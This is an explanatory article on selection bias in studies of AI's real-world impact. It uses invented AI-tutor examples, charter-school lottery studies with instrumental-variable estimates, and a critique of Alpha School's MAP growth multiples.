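# Selection effects in studies of AI's real-world impact

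## What an impact study compares, and how selection distorts it

A selection effect is a distortion that comes from how people ended up in the groups a study compares. Researchers who want to know whether an AI tutor raises grades usually have results from people who used it and people who did not, but the two groups often differed before the tool existed. Economists and epidemiologists met the same problem in studies of job training, class size and drinking water, and their methods for handling it also apply to studies of AI.

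Suppose a company sells an AI study assistant to schools, and each student decides whether to use it. At the end of the year, the students who used it average 110 on a test and the others average 95. (These numbers, and those in later examples based on them, are invented.) The company advertises a gain of 15 points. But students who sign up for an optional study aid may be more motivated or better organized than their classmates, or have parents who check their homework. Some of the 15-point gap might exist even if nobody had the assistant.

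### The observed gap and its parts

To measure the assistant's effect, the company would need to know the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same people without the tool. Nobody can observe this, because each student goes through the year only once. Researchers have to use a stand-in, usually another group of people, and the quality of that stand-in limits the quality of the study.

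The assistant's effect on one student is the difference between that student's scores with and without it. Averaging this difference over the students who took up the assistant gives the average effect on adopters. The average effect on everyone also includes what the assistant would have done for students who never used it. A school deciding whether to renew licences for its current users needs the average effect on adopters, while a ministry considering giving the assistant to every pupil needs the average effect on everyone.

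What the company has measured is neither. Its 15 points obey an identity:

observed gap = average effect on adopters + selection bias

Selection bias is the part of the gap that would exist even if nobody had the tool. In symbols, let Y₁ be a person's score with the tool and Y₀ the same person's score without it. Let D be 1 for adopters and 0 for everyone else, and let E[ ] stand for an average. Then:

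E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0] = (E[Y₁ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=1]) + (E[Y₀ | D=1] − E[Y₀ | D=0])

The first bracket on the right is the average effect on adopters, and the second is the selection bias. The adopters' average without the tool, E[Y₀ | D=1], appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels and the identity holds for any data. The textbook chapter *Selection Problem* gives the identity in the same form, and *Mostly Harmless Econometrics* (Angrist and Pischke, 2008), a standard manual for economists, also uses the name "selection problem". A researcher, however, sees only the left-hand side.

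Suppose someone could see the missing scores. The adopters, 30% of the students, would have averaged 106 without the assistant, and the other 70% would have averaged 96 with it.

| | Share of students | Score without the tool | Score with the tool | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 30% | 106 (unseen) | 110 | 4 |
| Non-adopters | 70% | 95 | 96 (unseen) | 1 |
| Everyone | 100% | 98.3 | 100.2 | 1.9 |

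Of the 15-point gap, 4 points are the assistant's effect on its users and 11 are selection bias. The average effect across all pupils is smaller, at 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9 points. A ministry that bought the assistant for every pupil, expecting the advertised 15 points, would overestimate the average gain by a factor of nearly eight.

Real gaps can shrink just as much. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds. In the 2025 round, according to the OECD's *Student school life and beyond*, students in schools whose principals reported a lack of digital resources scored 13 points lower in science than other students. Once the analysts took account of the social and economic background of students and schools, the difference was 2 points. Most of what looked like the cost of missing computers went with being poor. (Statistical adjustment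 of this kind handles only the differences that somebody has measured.)

### Starting level and gains

The invented students who adopted the assistant differ from those who didn't in two ways that are easy to confuse. Adopters would have scored 11 points higher even without the assistant, which is selection on starting level. The assistant also helps adopters more, by 4 points compared with 1 for the others. If they were more likely to adopt it because it would help them more, that is selection on gains. Selection on gains can also work in the opposite direction, when the people a tool would help most are the least likely to get it, perhaps because they have no computer at home.

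The 15-point gap consists of 1.9 points of average effect across all students, 11 points of difference in starting level, and 2.1 points that arise because adopters gain more than other students would. The 2.1 points are the non-adopters' share of the students (0.7) times the difference in gains (3 points).

Selection on starting level makes the estimate wrong even for the people in the study. The company reports an effect of 15, but the true effect for its users is 4. Economists say that such a study lacks internal validity. Selection on gains causes a problem when the result is applied to other people. Even if the company had correctly estimated 4, that figure would mislead a ministry that applied it to all pupils. The estimate would lack external validity, which means that it would not hold for people, places or times outside the study.

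People adopt AI for a mixture of reasons that varies from person to person. In *A triangular treatment effect model with random coefficients in the selection equation*, Gautier and Hoderlein (2011) statistically model people who differ both in how they choose whether to take a treatment and in how much it does for them. They warn that ignoring self-selection gives a misleading picture of how well the treatment works.

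### What random assignment does

*Empirical Strategies in Economics*, Angrist's Nobel lecture (2021), traces the idea to London's cholera epidemics. In 1853 the statistician William Farr wrote that measuring the effect of bad water would require two groups of people alike in everything except their water supply, and that London offered no such comparison. Two years later the physician John Snow described one. About 300,000 Londoners of every age, rank and occupation had received either sewage-tainted or clean water "without their choice, and, in some cases, without their knowledge". Because the households had not chosen their water for reasons connected with their health, those with clean water could be used to estimate what would have happened to the others if their water had been clean too.

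Random assignment produces this situation on purpose, by letting chance decide who gets the tool. If a coin is tossed for each of 1,000 of the invented students, about 500 get the assistant. Around 150 of those would have chosen it anyway and 350 would not, and the 500 without it have much the same make-up. Both groups would average about 98.3 if nobody had the assistant. Apart from luck, which matters less as the groups grow, E[Y₀ | D=1] now equals E[Y₀ | D=0], so the selection bias is zero and the gap at the end of the year is the effect of the tool. The coin also evens out traits that no one measured, such as ambition or a quiet bedroom.

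If every student who gets the assistant uses it, this trial yields 1.9, the average effect on everyone. (If those who would not have chosen it leave it unopened, the trial measures the effect of being offered the tool, which is smaller.)

Suppose instead that the company tosses its coin only among students who have already signed up, so that half of them get the assistant now and half must wait a year. The groups average 110 and 106, and the company reports an effect of 4. That figure is correct for the volunteers, but it is more than double the effect the assistant would have across the whole student body, because students decided for themselves whether to sign up, and the ones who signed up benefit more. Random assignment removes selection on starting level, but it does not remove selection on gains when the people in the trial gain more, or less, than the people outside it.

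The results of university studies can depend on which instructors choose to use AI and on which students are studied. Bartanen (2026), an education professor, points out in the commentary *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* that instructors everywhere are trying out AI in their courses, and that their choices are related to who they are, where they work and what they teach. A comparison between a professor who welcomes chatbots and one who bans them therefore also reflects other differences between the two. Liu, Sweet and colleagues, in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, avoided this problem with a randomized trial of 2,379 undergraduates and 30 instructors at a large American public university. Among sections of the same course, access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (SD), a measure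 of how spread out scores are. Across all courses the drop was a less certain 0.29 SD. The estimated losses were larger for first-generation students, those whose parents did not go to college. A university with many more such students could therefore see a different average effect from the same tutor, even in a well-run trial.

Younger students may respond differently. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tutors. One found tentative evidence that a little AI-powered maths practice might help struggling middle schoolers. In the other, an AI assistant hurt college students' engagement and grades. These results don't contradict each other, because the students and the tools were different.

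An effect can also fail to carry over from one decade to the next. Angrist and the economist Victor Lavy studied a rule in Israeli schools that capped classes at 40 pupils, so that a year group of 41 usually became two small classes. In data from 1991, the drop in class size at that threshold came with higher test scores. When Angrist and other colleagues applied the same method to the same rule with data for 2002 to 2011, they found effects close to zero.

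AI research has hardly begun to collect such repeat studies. The AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review of AI in schooling from kindergarten to twelfth grade, counts 52 papers with causal evidence, up from 20 in March 2026. Only five of the new studies of tools for students took place in American K-12 schools, and the reviewers warn against generalizing the findings broadly to those schools. In studies of work, the review *AI and jobs* (2025) finds that labour force surveys and administrative records show modest effects of generative AI on productivity and employment, while experiments and online freelancing data show larger ones. It attributes the difference mainly to slow adjustment by firms and uneven adoption. If so, the experiments may be right about their participants but still predict the effects on the economy poorly.

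### When selection makes a tool look worse

In the examples so far, selection has made the tool look better than it is, but it can just as easily make it look worse. Suppose the students who use a chatbot are mostly those who are struggling. They average 80 with its help and would have averaged 74 without it, while their classmates, who don't use it, average 90. The observed gap is −10, the sum of an effect of +6 and a selection bias of −16. A school that banned the chatbot because of this gap would lower its users' average from 80 to 74.

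Selection may have distorted research on class size. A well-known 1986 research survey concluded that resources such as class size correlate at best weakly with achievement. Angrist notes that a later analysis of a rare randomized trial of small classes suggested that selection bias may explain this weak correlation. Putting struggling pupils into small classes would weaken the correlation even if small classes raised achievement.

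Selection may also affect the most widely reported numbers on AI in schools. The OECD (2026) reported that students who said they did not use AI to draft their writing assignments outperformed those who said they did. Hong (2026), in the *Fortune* article *Students are using AI in school and test scores are down*, presented these PISA results as showing that AI "has led to a decline in multiple student skills", though the article later quotes the OECD's caution that the pattern may reflect "a complex mix of who adopts AI and how they use it". PISA tests each student once, so it cannot show whether the students who used AI were already behind before they started using it.

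Differences in family background do not explain why students who use AI for specific tasks such as drafting and summarizing score lower than students who don't. According to the OECD, students who report no AI use for schoolwork tend to come from poorer homes. Poorer students usually score lower, so this selection should make non-users look worse. If selection explains the gap, it must involve some other difference, such as weak students relying on chatbots because they are weak. There is slight evidence of such differences in the survey answers, where students who avoid AI for those tasks report seeking help more readily than occasional users do. But the results are also consistent with AI use lowering scores.

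Selection can also occur at the level of whole countries. Countries where school bans on mobile phones are more common tend to have lower average science scores, although students in schools with bans report less distraction. In those schools, 27% say classmates are distracted in most or all science lessons, against 32% in schools with neither a ban nor subject-specific rules on devices. The OECD suggests that low-scoring systems may have brought in bans as a remedy. Changes in how common bans are since 2022 show no link with changes in average scores. The OECD similarly guesses that weaker systems may have adopted AI more quickly to make up lost ground.

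### Where selection enters

Selection can get into a study of an AI tool at six points.

- People and firms choose whether to adopt the tool. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, looked at estimates of AI's link with employment that rest on chat logs from AI platforms, whose users are not a cross-section of the workforce. Reweighting the logs to match actual employment shrank the estimates by 42 to 93 percent.
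- The tool's maker, or the school or hospital running it, may pick or screen the users.
- Some people with access use the tool every day and others hardly open it, and heavy users may differ from light ones in diligence, need or spare time.
- People agree to join a study or decline, and sometimes decide which of their tasks the researchers will see.
- Participants drop out before anyone measures the outcome, and the ones who found the tool useless may be the first to go.
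- Firms, funders and researchers decide which results to publish. In Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026), the American education funder promised a synopsis of every evaluation of AI tools that it had commissioned for the 2025–26 school year, including the disappointing ones.

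## What charter-school lotteries measure

In the United States, families choose whether to apply to a charter school, and a lottery often decides whether their child gets a place. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used these lotteries to separate a school's effect from the advantages its students already had.

A charter school is a free public school that largely sets its own curriculum, budget and staffing under a contract, called a charter, which a public authorizer typically reviews every five years. Minnesota passed the first charter law in 1991. By the mid-2010s, about 7,000 charter schools taught some three million children, more than 5% of American public school pupils, according to *What Can We Learn from Charter School Lotteries?* (Chabrier, Cohodes and Oreopoulos, 2016).

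Any child who lives in the area can attend a charter school, but somebody has to apply, and in Boston each school requires a separate application. Parents who apply may also help more with homework or insist on an early bedtime, so comparing charter students with district students is open to selection bias. *Accountability and Flexibility in Public Schools* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues, 2011) reports that students at Boston's charter high schools had scored about half a standard deviation higher in eighth grade, before high school began, than students at the city's traditional high schools. They were also less poor. State data include earlier scores and family income but don't measure parents' determination.

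When a charter school has more applicants than places, it must admit students by lottery. Some states let schools give priority to certain children, such as siblings of current pupils, but chance decides among the rest. In some poor urban neighborhoods, fewer than 20% of applicants get in. Everyone in the lottery comes from a family that applied, so winners and losers differ beforehand only by luck. Alpha School, a private school built around AI tutoring, chooses its own students, so it has no comparable group of losers. Unbound Academy, a charter school that uses Alpha's model, would have such a group only in a year when it had more applicants than places.

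### Offer, enrolment and effect

To get an estimate from a school's lottery, researchers match its list of applicants to state records of enrolment and test scores. They leave out children whose places did not depend on chance, mainly siblings with guaranteed seats. Then they record who received an offer. In an example from Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues, 200 children apply for 100 places. The school makes 100 offers in March and, after some families decline, another 50 by August to children further down the list. Researchers can count the 100 early offers or all 150. The Boston team preferred to count every offer because it trusted those records more, and it found broadly similar results with the early offers alone.

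A lottery offer doesn't fully determine whether a child attends a charter school. About a fifth of Boston's lottery winners never attended one, and some losers got in later, from a waiting list, through another year's lottery, or because a sibling won a place. Comparing the children who attended with those who didn't would reintroduce the selection effects that the random lottery removed. A family that turns down a place may have found a better school or be in the middle of a crisis, and a family that gets in after losing is probably unusually persistent.

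Researchers therefore start by comparing all the winners with all the losers, wherever they went to school. The difference is the intention-to-treat effect, the average effect of being offered a place. Because the offers were random, this comparison avoids selection bias. A city that is considering funding more charter places, and expects some families to decline them, may want this number. A parent deciding whether to send a child needs the effect of attending, which this number understates because some winners stayed away and some losers got in.

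Researchers then measure how much the offer changed attendance. If they divide the intention-to-treat effect by this difference, they get the complier effect, which is the average effect on children who attend because they received an offer and would not otherwise have done so:

complier effect = intention-to-treat effect ÷ (share of winners who attend − share of losers who attend)

In symbols, let Z be 1 for children who received an offer and 0 for those who didn't, let D be 1 for children who attended, and let Y be the test score. Then:

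complier effect = (E[Y | Z=1] − E[Y | Z=0]) / (E[D | Z=1] − E[D | Z=0])

Economists usually call this the local average treatment effect. They call the lottery offer an instrumental variable, which is something that changes who gets a treatment and affects the outcome only through that treatment.

### A worked example

Suppose that 500 of 1,000 children win a hypothetical lottery. Of the winners, 80% attend the charter school, as do 15% of the losers. A year later, the winners score an average of 0.12 SD below the state mean and the losers 0.25 SD below it. The intention-to-treat effect is 0.13 SD and the difference in attendance is 65 percentage points, so the complier effect is 0.13 ÷ 0.65 = 0.20 SD.

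The division works because the applicants fall into groups that respond differently to an offer.

| Applicants | Share | Attend with an offer | Attend without one | Average score with an offer | Average score without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would get in either way | 15% | yes | yes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Attend only with an offer (compliers) | 65% | yes | no | −0.10 | −0.30 |
| Would stay away either way | 20% | no | no | −0.50 | −0.50 |
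| All applicants | 100% | 80% | 15% | −0.12 | −0.25 |

The offer doesn't change where the children in the top and third rows go to school, so it doesn't change their scores. The whole 0.13 comes from the compliers, who make up 65% of applicants and gain 0.20 each (0.65 × 0.20 = 0.13).

Researchers who ignored the lottery and compared the 475 children who attended with the 525 who didn't would have found a gap of about 0.40 SD, twice the true effect. Half of that gap would come from the determined families in the top row and the reluctant ones in the third row.

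Researchers can't identify individual compliers, because a winner who attends might have got in anyway, and a loser who stays away might have turned down an offer. But they can calculate the share of applicants who are compliers. In this example, 15% of losers attend, which gives the share who would always get in, and 20% of winners don't attend, which gives the share who would never go. The remaining 65% are compliers, and the lottery estimates the effect of attending only for them.

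### When the ratio is right

The division gives the complier effect only under certain conditions, and researchers can test some of them better than others.

Lottery offers have to be random, so researchers check whether winners and losers were alike before the draw in characteristics such as earlier scores, sex and family income. In Boston, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found the two groups reasonably alike at the schools they kept in their study. They left out one high school, Health Careers Academy, because winners' and losers' earlier scores differed so much that they judged its lotteries substantially non-random.

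The offer also has to change attendance, preferably by a lot. Suppose bad luck in the draw pushes the intention-to-treat effect up by 0.02 SD. The resulting error in the complier effect is 0.03 SD if the offer changes attendance by 65 percentage points, but 0.20 SD, as large as the effect in the example, if it changes attendance by only 10.

The lottery estimate assumes that the offer can affect scores only through attendance, which is harder to check. Hastings, Nielson and Zimmerman, whose work Chabrier and colleagues describe, studied an unnamed urban district in the months after its school-choice lottery, before the winners started at their new schools. The winners' truancy rate was already 7% lower than the losers'. If winning alone also raised every winner's test score by, say, 0.02 SD, then only 0.11 of the 0.13 in the example would come from attendance. The true complier effect would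 be 0.17, but the ratio would still give 0.20.

Finally, there must be no children who would attend the charter school if they lost the lottery but not if they won, because their results would enter the calculation with the wrong sign. There are probably few such children in school admissions.

Most charter studies put years of attendance in the denominator, rather than whether a student attended at all, so they report an effect per year. Reading the result this way assumes that each year adds about the same amount, but a student's first year in a school with a very strict routine, for example, may add more or less than later years.

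### Entering the same lotteries

If each school admits half its applicants, a child who enters two lotteries has a 75% chance of an offer, compared with 50% for a child who enters one. Children with two applications would be over-represented among the winners, and their parents may well be more energetic. A study that compared all winners with all losers would therefore bring back the bias that the lotteries had removed.

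Researchers compare winners and losers only within a risk set, a group of children who entered exactly the same lotteries in the same year and for the same grade. Everyone in a risk set had the same chance of winning, so only luck separates the winners from the losers. The study then averages the results over all the risk sets. In Boston, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also checked whether a few risk sets were driving the result. For each of 19 risk sets, they plotted the difference between winners and losers in middle-school maths scores against the difference in years of charter attendance. The points lay close to a line with a slope of 0.46 SD per year.

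### Children who disappear from the data

Lottery winners and losers are alike on average on the day of the draw, but they may differ by the time the state tests them. Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, doesn't bias the comparison if it is random in both groups. But if the strongest students among the losers leave for private schools, the remaining losers will score lower on average, and the charter will look better than it is.

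A simple check is to compare the shares of winners and losers who have a test score. In Boston, about 80% of losers had one. Winners were 3 to 4 percentage points more likely to have one in middle school and equally likely in high school. The team re-estimated the effects using only the groups of middle-school applicants in which winners and losers had nearly equal follow-up, and got similar results.

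Arnold Ventures, an American philanthropy that reviews trials, looked at three lottery studies of oversubscribed charter schools in New Mexico. It considered the elementary-school and middle-school results inconclusive because lottery winners and losers had dropped out of the studies at rates that differed too much. The high-school study was well run but probably too small to detect an effect.

Critics of charter schools also worry that the schools raise their results by pushing weak students out. This would inflate a charter's published averages but have no direct effect on a lottery estimate, because a winner who leaves after a month still counts as a winner. It could affect the estimate indirectly if the remaining classmates learn more once disruptive students have gone. In Boston, after setting aside ordinary moves between schools, Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues found that winners and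 losers of middle-school lotteries changed schools at about the same rate. High-school winners were 5 to 6 percentage points more likely than losers to change schools. Most of that difference came from a single school, and removing its applicants left the estimated effects essentially unchanged.

### Boston

The Boston study used lotteries at five middle schools and three high schools. In middle-school maths, lottery winners outscored losers by 0.40 SD. Winners had spent about one more year in charter schools, on average, so the effect per year was similar, at 0.42 SD. After adjustment for students' backgrounds and earlier scores, the effect per year was 0.36 SD in maths and 0.20 SD in English.

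The high-school results show why it matters to divide the score gap by the added years of attendance. Lottery winners outscored losers in maths by only 0.19 SD, less than half the middle-school gap, but an offer had added only about half a year of charter attendance. The gain per year of attendance was therefore 0.35 SD, much the same as in the middle schools.

These are very large effects for a school. The gap between Black and white students in Massachusetts is about 0.7 to 0.8 SD, and Chabrier and colleagues calculate that three years at a Boston charter would close it if the yearly gains accumulate.

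Boston's pilot schools have some of a charter's freedoms but belong to the school district and keep most union rules. Many also admit by lottery, and the same researchers applied the same method to them. The estimated effects were mostly close to zero, and one estimate for middle-school maths was negative. This is some evidence that the charter gains did not come from the excitement of winning a lottery place, which pilot-school winners might also have felt.

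Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues then asked whether they had needed the lotteries. They estimated the effects again using statistical controls, comparing charter students with other Boston students who had similar backgrounds and earlier scores. They did this for both the charters in the lottery study and the city's other charters. The figures below are in SD per year.

| | Lottery estimate | Statistical controls, same schools | Statistical controls, other Boston charters |
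|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-school maths | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Middle-school English | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| High-school maths | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| High-school English | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.17 |

For the schools in the lottery study, estimates that controlled for students' earlier test scores came close to the lottery estimates. Either those scores capture most of what makes charter families different or, as the team noted, there was not much selection bias to begin with. The estimated effects for the other charters were roughly half as large. Boston's popular charters seem to be better than the rest, so the lottery results apply to them and overstate the effect of the city's charters in general.

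Controlled estimates matched lottery results less well elsewhere. For Boston's pilot high schools, the controlled estimate was a gain of 0.17 SD a year in maths, while the lottery estimate was 0.02 and not distinguishable from zero. Chabrier and colleagues report that controls also seem to overstate the effects of charter middle schools outside the cities of Massachusetts. A researcher with only the controlled estimates could not have told which ones were close to the lottery results.

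### 113 schools and a national sample

Boston's charters were exceptional. Chabrier and colleagues pooled lottery estimates for 113 schools from eight studies and found that a year at one of these schools raised scores by an average of 0.080 SD in maths and 0.046 SD in English. The maths gain is less than a quarter of the Boston figure. Effects also varied widely between schools. Some raised maths scores by more than half an SD per year and others seemed to lower them, but many single-school estimates are imprecise, so part of the spread is noise.

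The largest national lottery study, *The Evaluation of Charter School Impacts* (Gleason, Clark and colleagues, 2010), found no average gain. The US Department of Education published the study, which followed 2,330 applicants to 36 charter middle schools in 15 states. The researchers found 77 schools willing to take part, but only 36 had long enough waiting lists. Schools and students joined in early 2005 and early 2006, and the researchers collected two years of records, test scores and surveys. Comparing lottery winners with losers over those two years gave a yearly effect of −0.04 SD in both reading and maths, which is not distinguishable from zero.

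Part of the difference between Boston and the national sample comes from the schools that lottery losers attended. A lottery compares a charter with those schools, so the same charter would appear more effective in a city with bad district schools than in a prosperous suburb. In Massachusetts, the average urban charter raised maths scores by 0.25 SD per year, while the average non-urban charter had an effect of −0.07 SD, which is close to zero given its margin of error. Chabrier and colleagues found a strong relationship between each charter's effect and the average score at the schools its lottery losers attended. For every SD by which those schools' scores were higher, the charter's yearly effect in maths was about 0.63 SD smaller. In the national data, it was 0.23 SD smaller.

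Most of the charters in the Boston lottery study follow the "No Excuses" approach, with strict discipline, long school days, frequent feedback to teachers and a lot of tutoring. In Massachusetts, two-thirds of urban charters, but no non-urban ones, described themselves this way. The Boston team therefore presented its estimates as showing what this kind of charter can achieve, not the effect of charter schools in general.

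### Schools that hold no lottery

Lottery studies can include only schools with more applicants than places, and most charter schools don't have that many applicants. The national evaluators estimated that about 26% of charter middle schools were likely to be oversubscribed in 2006–07. An essay from the Shanker Institute, an American think tank, cites a national study in which fewer than 15% of charter middle schools could be included in a lottery-based analysis.

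To be studied, a school with a lottery must also have kept the lottery records, which Massachusetts law did not require, and must usually be willing to share them. One study of schools that belong to charter chains could use only 16 of 109. Ten Boston charter schools with middle-school grades were operating when Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues gathered their data. Their study included five, leaving out four with inadequate records and one that was too new. Schools that had already closed were also missing, and closed charters have often been short of applicants. Almost all of these filters probably favor good schools. The effect of record-keeping is less clear, because poor records may be a sign of a badly run school or, as the researchers point out, of one that spends its time on teaching. Similar filters can affect pilots of AI tools when a company or school district picks the sites.

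Even in Massachusetts, where 87% of charters had waiting lists in the autumn of 2022, the most complete collection of lottery records covers 32 of the 94 charter middle and high schools that operated between 2002 and 2022.

### Families who never apply

A lottery also leaves out the children whose parents did not enter it. If applicants benefit more from charter schools than other children would (selection on gains), the result would overstate the average benefit in a city that wants to turn all its schools into charters.

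School takeovers provide one test. In a takeover, the authorities close a failing district school and reopen it as a charter, and children already enrolled can stay without applying. In *Charters without Lotteries*, Abdulkadiroğlu, Angrist and colleagues (2016) compared children in New Orleans and Boston whose schools were about to become charters with similar children at similar schools that had not yet been taken over. They treated the automatic right to a place like a lottery offer and, as in the lottery studies, divided the difference in scores by the difference in charter attendance.

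In New Orleans, a year at a takeover charter raised scores by 0.36 SD in maths and 0.15 SD in English. Chabrier and colleagues note that these gains are at least as large as the lottery estimates for urban charters in Massachusetts. In Boston, a direct comparison was possible because one takeover school, UP Academy, later had enough applicants to require a lottery. Lottery winners there gained 0.27 SD per year in maths and 0.12 SD in English. Children who had stayed on after the takeover gained at least as much, even though they started 0.24 SD behind the lottery entrants in English.

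This evidence is weaker than a lottery's because it depends on how well the researchers matched the schools and adjusted for any effects of a takeover that don't come from attending a charter. Takeovers also happen at failing schools, where the alternative to a charter is poor. According to a 2014 version of the study, this worse alternative explains why children in Boston who stayed on gained more in reading than the lottery winners. Still, the results count against the idea that charters in these cities worked only for families keen enough to apply.

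*The Demand for Effective Charter Schools* (Walters, 2014) estimates the gains from charter schools for every kind of family, including those that don't apply. It combines Boston's charter-school lotteries, which measure what a charter does for children who applied, with the distance from each child's home to each charter school, which affects who applies. A family that lives around the corner from a charter may apply even if it is only mildly interested, while one that lives across the city will probably apply only if it really wants a place. If the less eager applicants who live nearby gain more than the eager ones who live far away, then gains rise as eagerness falls, and a statistical model can extend that pattern to families who didn't apply.

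Walters (2018) found that richer children and those with higher earlier scores were more likely to apply to charter schools, but charters did more for poor children and low scorers. Among children with the same observed characteristics, those less inclined to attend a charter would have gained more. In the working paper, the average effect would have been roughly 40% larger for children who didn't enroll in charters than it was for those who did. The published version, in the *Journal of Political Economy*, has the same pattern. A possible reason is that a good charter makes up for what some children don't get at home, while parents who already provide it are more likely to apply.

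The Boston lottery estimates therefore probably understate how much non-applicants would gain from charter schools. If people sought out whatever helps them most, we would expect the opposite, as with the invented study assistant, whose adopters gained more than everyone else. The conclusion about Boston depends on a model that assumes a single hidden preference drives families towards charter schools in general, but simpler evidence points the same way. At KIPP Lynn, a charter school near Boston, the average student gained 0.35 SD per year in maths, while children with limited English gained 0.42 and children with special needs gained 0.47.

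Building more charters would not necessarily deliver their large potential gains. In Walters's simulations, many of the families with the most to gain preferred district schools even when guaranteed a place at a nearby charter.

### How the effects changed over time

Cohodes and Roy (2023), in *Thirty Years of Charter Schools*, reviewed the lottery studies and concluded that charter schools can raise test scores and improve longer-term outcomes, especially for low-scoring, non-white and low-income students and those with disabilities. They stressed that the findings cover only oversubscribed schools in urban areas. The data were also getting old, covering 2000 to 2015 in 14 states, according to Ochoa's article on the review for the University of Michigan.

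A newer study, *Two Decades of Massachusetts Charter School Effects* (Kocks, 2026), suggests that the age of the data matters a great deal. It used lotteries with 34,569 applicants between 2002 and 2022. Over the whole period, a year in a charter school raised maths scores by 0.15 SD and English scores by 0.08 SD. The maths effect was 0.26 SD for students who applied from 2010 to 2014, but indistinguishable from zero for those who applied from 2015 to 2019. In the Boston area, it fell from 0.27 to −0.05 SD between the same two groups. For applicants from 2020 to 2022, it recovered to 0.14 SD statewide and to about its earlier level in the Boston area.

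Kocks tested several explanations for the drop. The decline began before Massachusetts introduced its new state exam and also appeared in SAT scores, so the new exam doesn't explain it. The addition of new, weaker schools can't explain it either, because the effect fell from 0.26 to −0.03 SD even for lotteries at schools already in the data in the early 2010s. The applicants changed little, apart from a small rise in the share of Hispanic students, who gain more than average. The remaining explanation is a change inside the schools, either the charters or the district schools they compete with. In the Boston area, the drop coincided with high turnover among charter school leaders and more teachers without expertise in their subject, but the timing doesn't prove that either caused it.

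Predictions made in 2015 from the earlier lotteries would have been badly wrong about the gains for that year's applicants, even though the draws were properly random. The estimates were right for the students in those lotteries but did not hold five years later, as also happened with the Israeli class-size rule. The figures for the newest applicants are less certain. An early offer added 1.33 years of charter attendance for those who applied between 2002 and 2009 but only 0.62 years for those who applied between 2020 and 2022, partly because the later applicants have had less time to attend and to sit the tests. Since the estimate is divided by this added attendance, the same amount of luck in the draw produces a larger error when the added attendance is smaller.

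## An AI school that chooses its students

Alpha School is a network of American private schools where children learn core subjects from adaptive software for about two hours a day. Adults called guides motivate the students instead of teaching lessons, and students spend afternoons in workshops on skills such as public speaking. By autumn 2026 the network had about 1,500 students on roughly 50 campuses, according to *Wealthy parents pay $75,000 for Alpha’s two-hour AI school day* (Arshad, 2026). Alpha School advertises that its students grow, on average, 2.6 times faster than their peers on MAP Growth, a test that millions of American children take. It bases this claim on a comparison with national norms.

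### The admission filters

Meyer, in *Does Alpha School Work for Regular Kids?*, pieced together the admissions process from Alpha's application pages and its founders' interviews. Alpha did not answer Meyer's questions about it. The main filters are:

- Parents must be able to pay tuition, which is generally $40,000 to $75,000 a year. The campus in Brownsville, Texas, charges $10,000.
- The child attends a trial, which lasts up to five hours for kindergartners and at least a full day for older children.
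- Parents complete an application and an interview. High-school applicants also submit a video and a take-home assignment.
- The child must be "functioning within a typical range of ability and independence", and no school may have suspended or expelled the child for bad behaviour.
- The child has to want to come. MacKenzie Price, Alpha's co-founder, tells children privately that they can back out, and offers to tell their parents that she turned them down. She also looks for "coachable" children, whom she has described as willing to take feedback and excited about the model.

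Tuition and behaviour records probably select mainly on starting level, since children from rich, settled homes tend to score well anywhere. The last filter looks more like selection on gains, because a child who is excited to work through lessons on a screen will probably learn more that way than one who hates it. In Alpha School's *Fall 2025 Academic Talk* (2025), Joe Liemandt, Alpha's principal, credits the results to "Ten percent technology. Ninety percent motivation." If Liemandt is right, Alpha screens applicants for motivation, the main thing that makes its model work.

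Price has replied to such criticism that children need no particular academic level to enrol or stay, and that many receive financial aid, GovTech reported. At Brownsville, half the students are children of SpaceX employees, and the other half come from low-income local families who pay little or nothing. One group of low-income second graders there rose from the 31st to the 84th percentile in maths in a year. That gain is Alpha's best evidence that wealth doesn't explain its results. But these families also chose the school, and a single grade at a small campus may contain only a handful of children.

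### How the growth figure works

MAP Growth adjusts the difficulty of its questions to each child's answers and uses the same scale in every grade, so a school can track a child's points over time. The test's maker, NWEA, publishes norms for how much students in each grade typically gain from a given starting score. Alpha compares its students with these norms:

growth multiple = points gained ÷ points that a typical student with the same starting score gains

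*Why parents love a school with bogus numbers* (Piper, 2026) gives the example of an average third-grade reader, for whom the norm is a gain of 7 points between autumn and winter. If the child gains 14, Alpha calls this "2x growth". The norm is a median, so half of all such children in the country gain more than 7 points without attending any special school.

Older students gain fewer points per year, which makes the number at the bottom of the fraction small. A ninth-grade reader at the 90th percentile typically gains only 0.23 points from autumn to spring. Piper points out that a gain of two points, which is within normal random variation, would count as almost nine times the expected growth. The same thing happens less dramatically in Alpha School's *Student Growth Summary Report* (2025), which covers about 150 students in the 2024–25 school year. These are its results for language usage,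 which tests grammar and writing:

| Grade | Students | Average points gained | Points projected | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 20.0 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 18 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 17 | 12.8 | 7.5 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 11 | 9.2 | 6.1 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 18 | 11.4 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 14 | 8.6 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20 | 6.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |

The eighth graders gained less than a third as many points as the second graders, but their multiple is twice as high.

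Averaging these multiples across students makes the problem worse. Suppose one student gains the expected 7 points, and the ninth-grade reader gains 2 points instead of the expected 0.23. Their multiples are 1 and 8.7, which average almost 5, but together they gained 9 points instead of the expected 7.23, or about 1.2 times as much. Piper reports that an Alpha parent alleges the school reaches its 2.6 figure by averaging this way.

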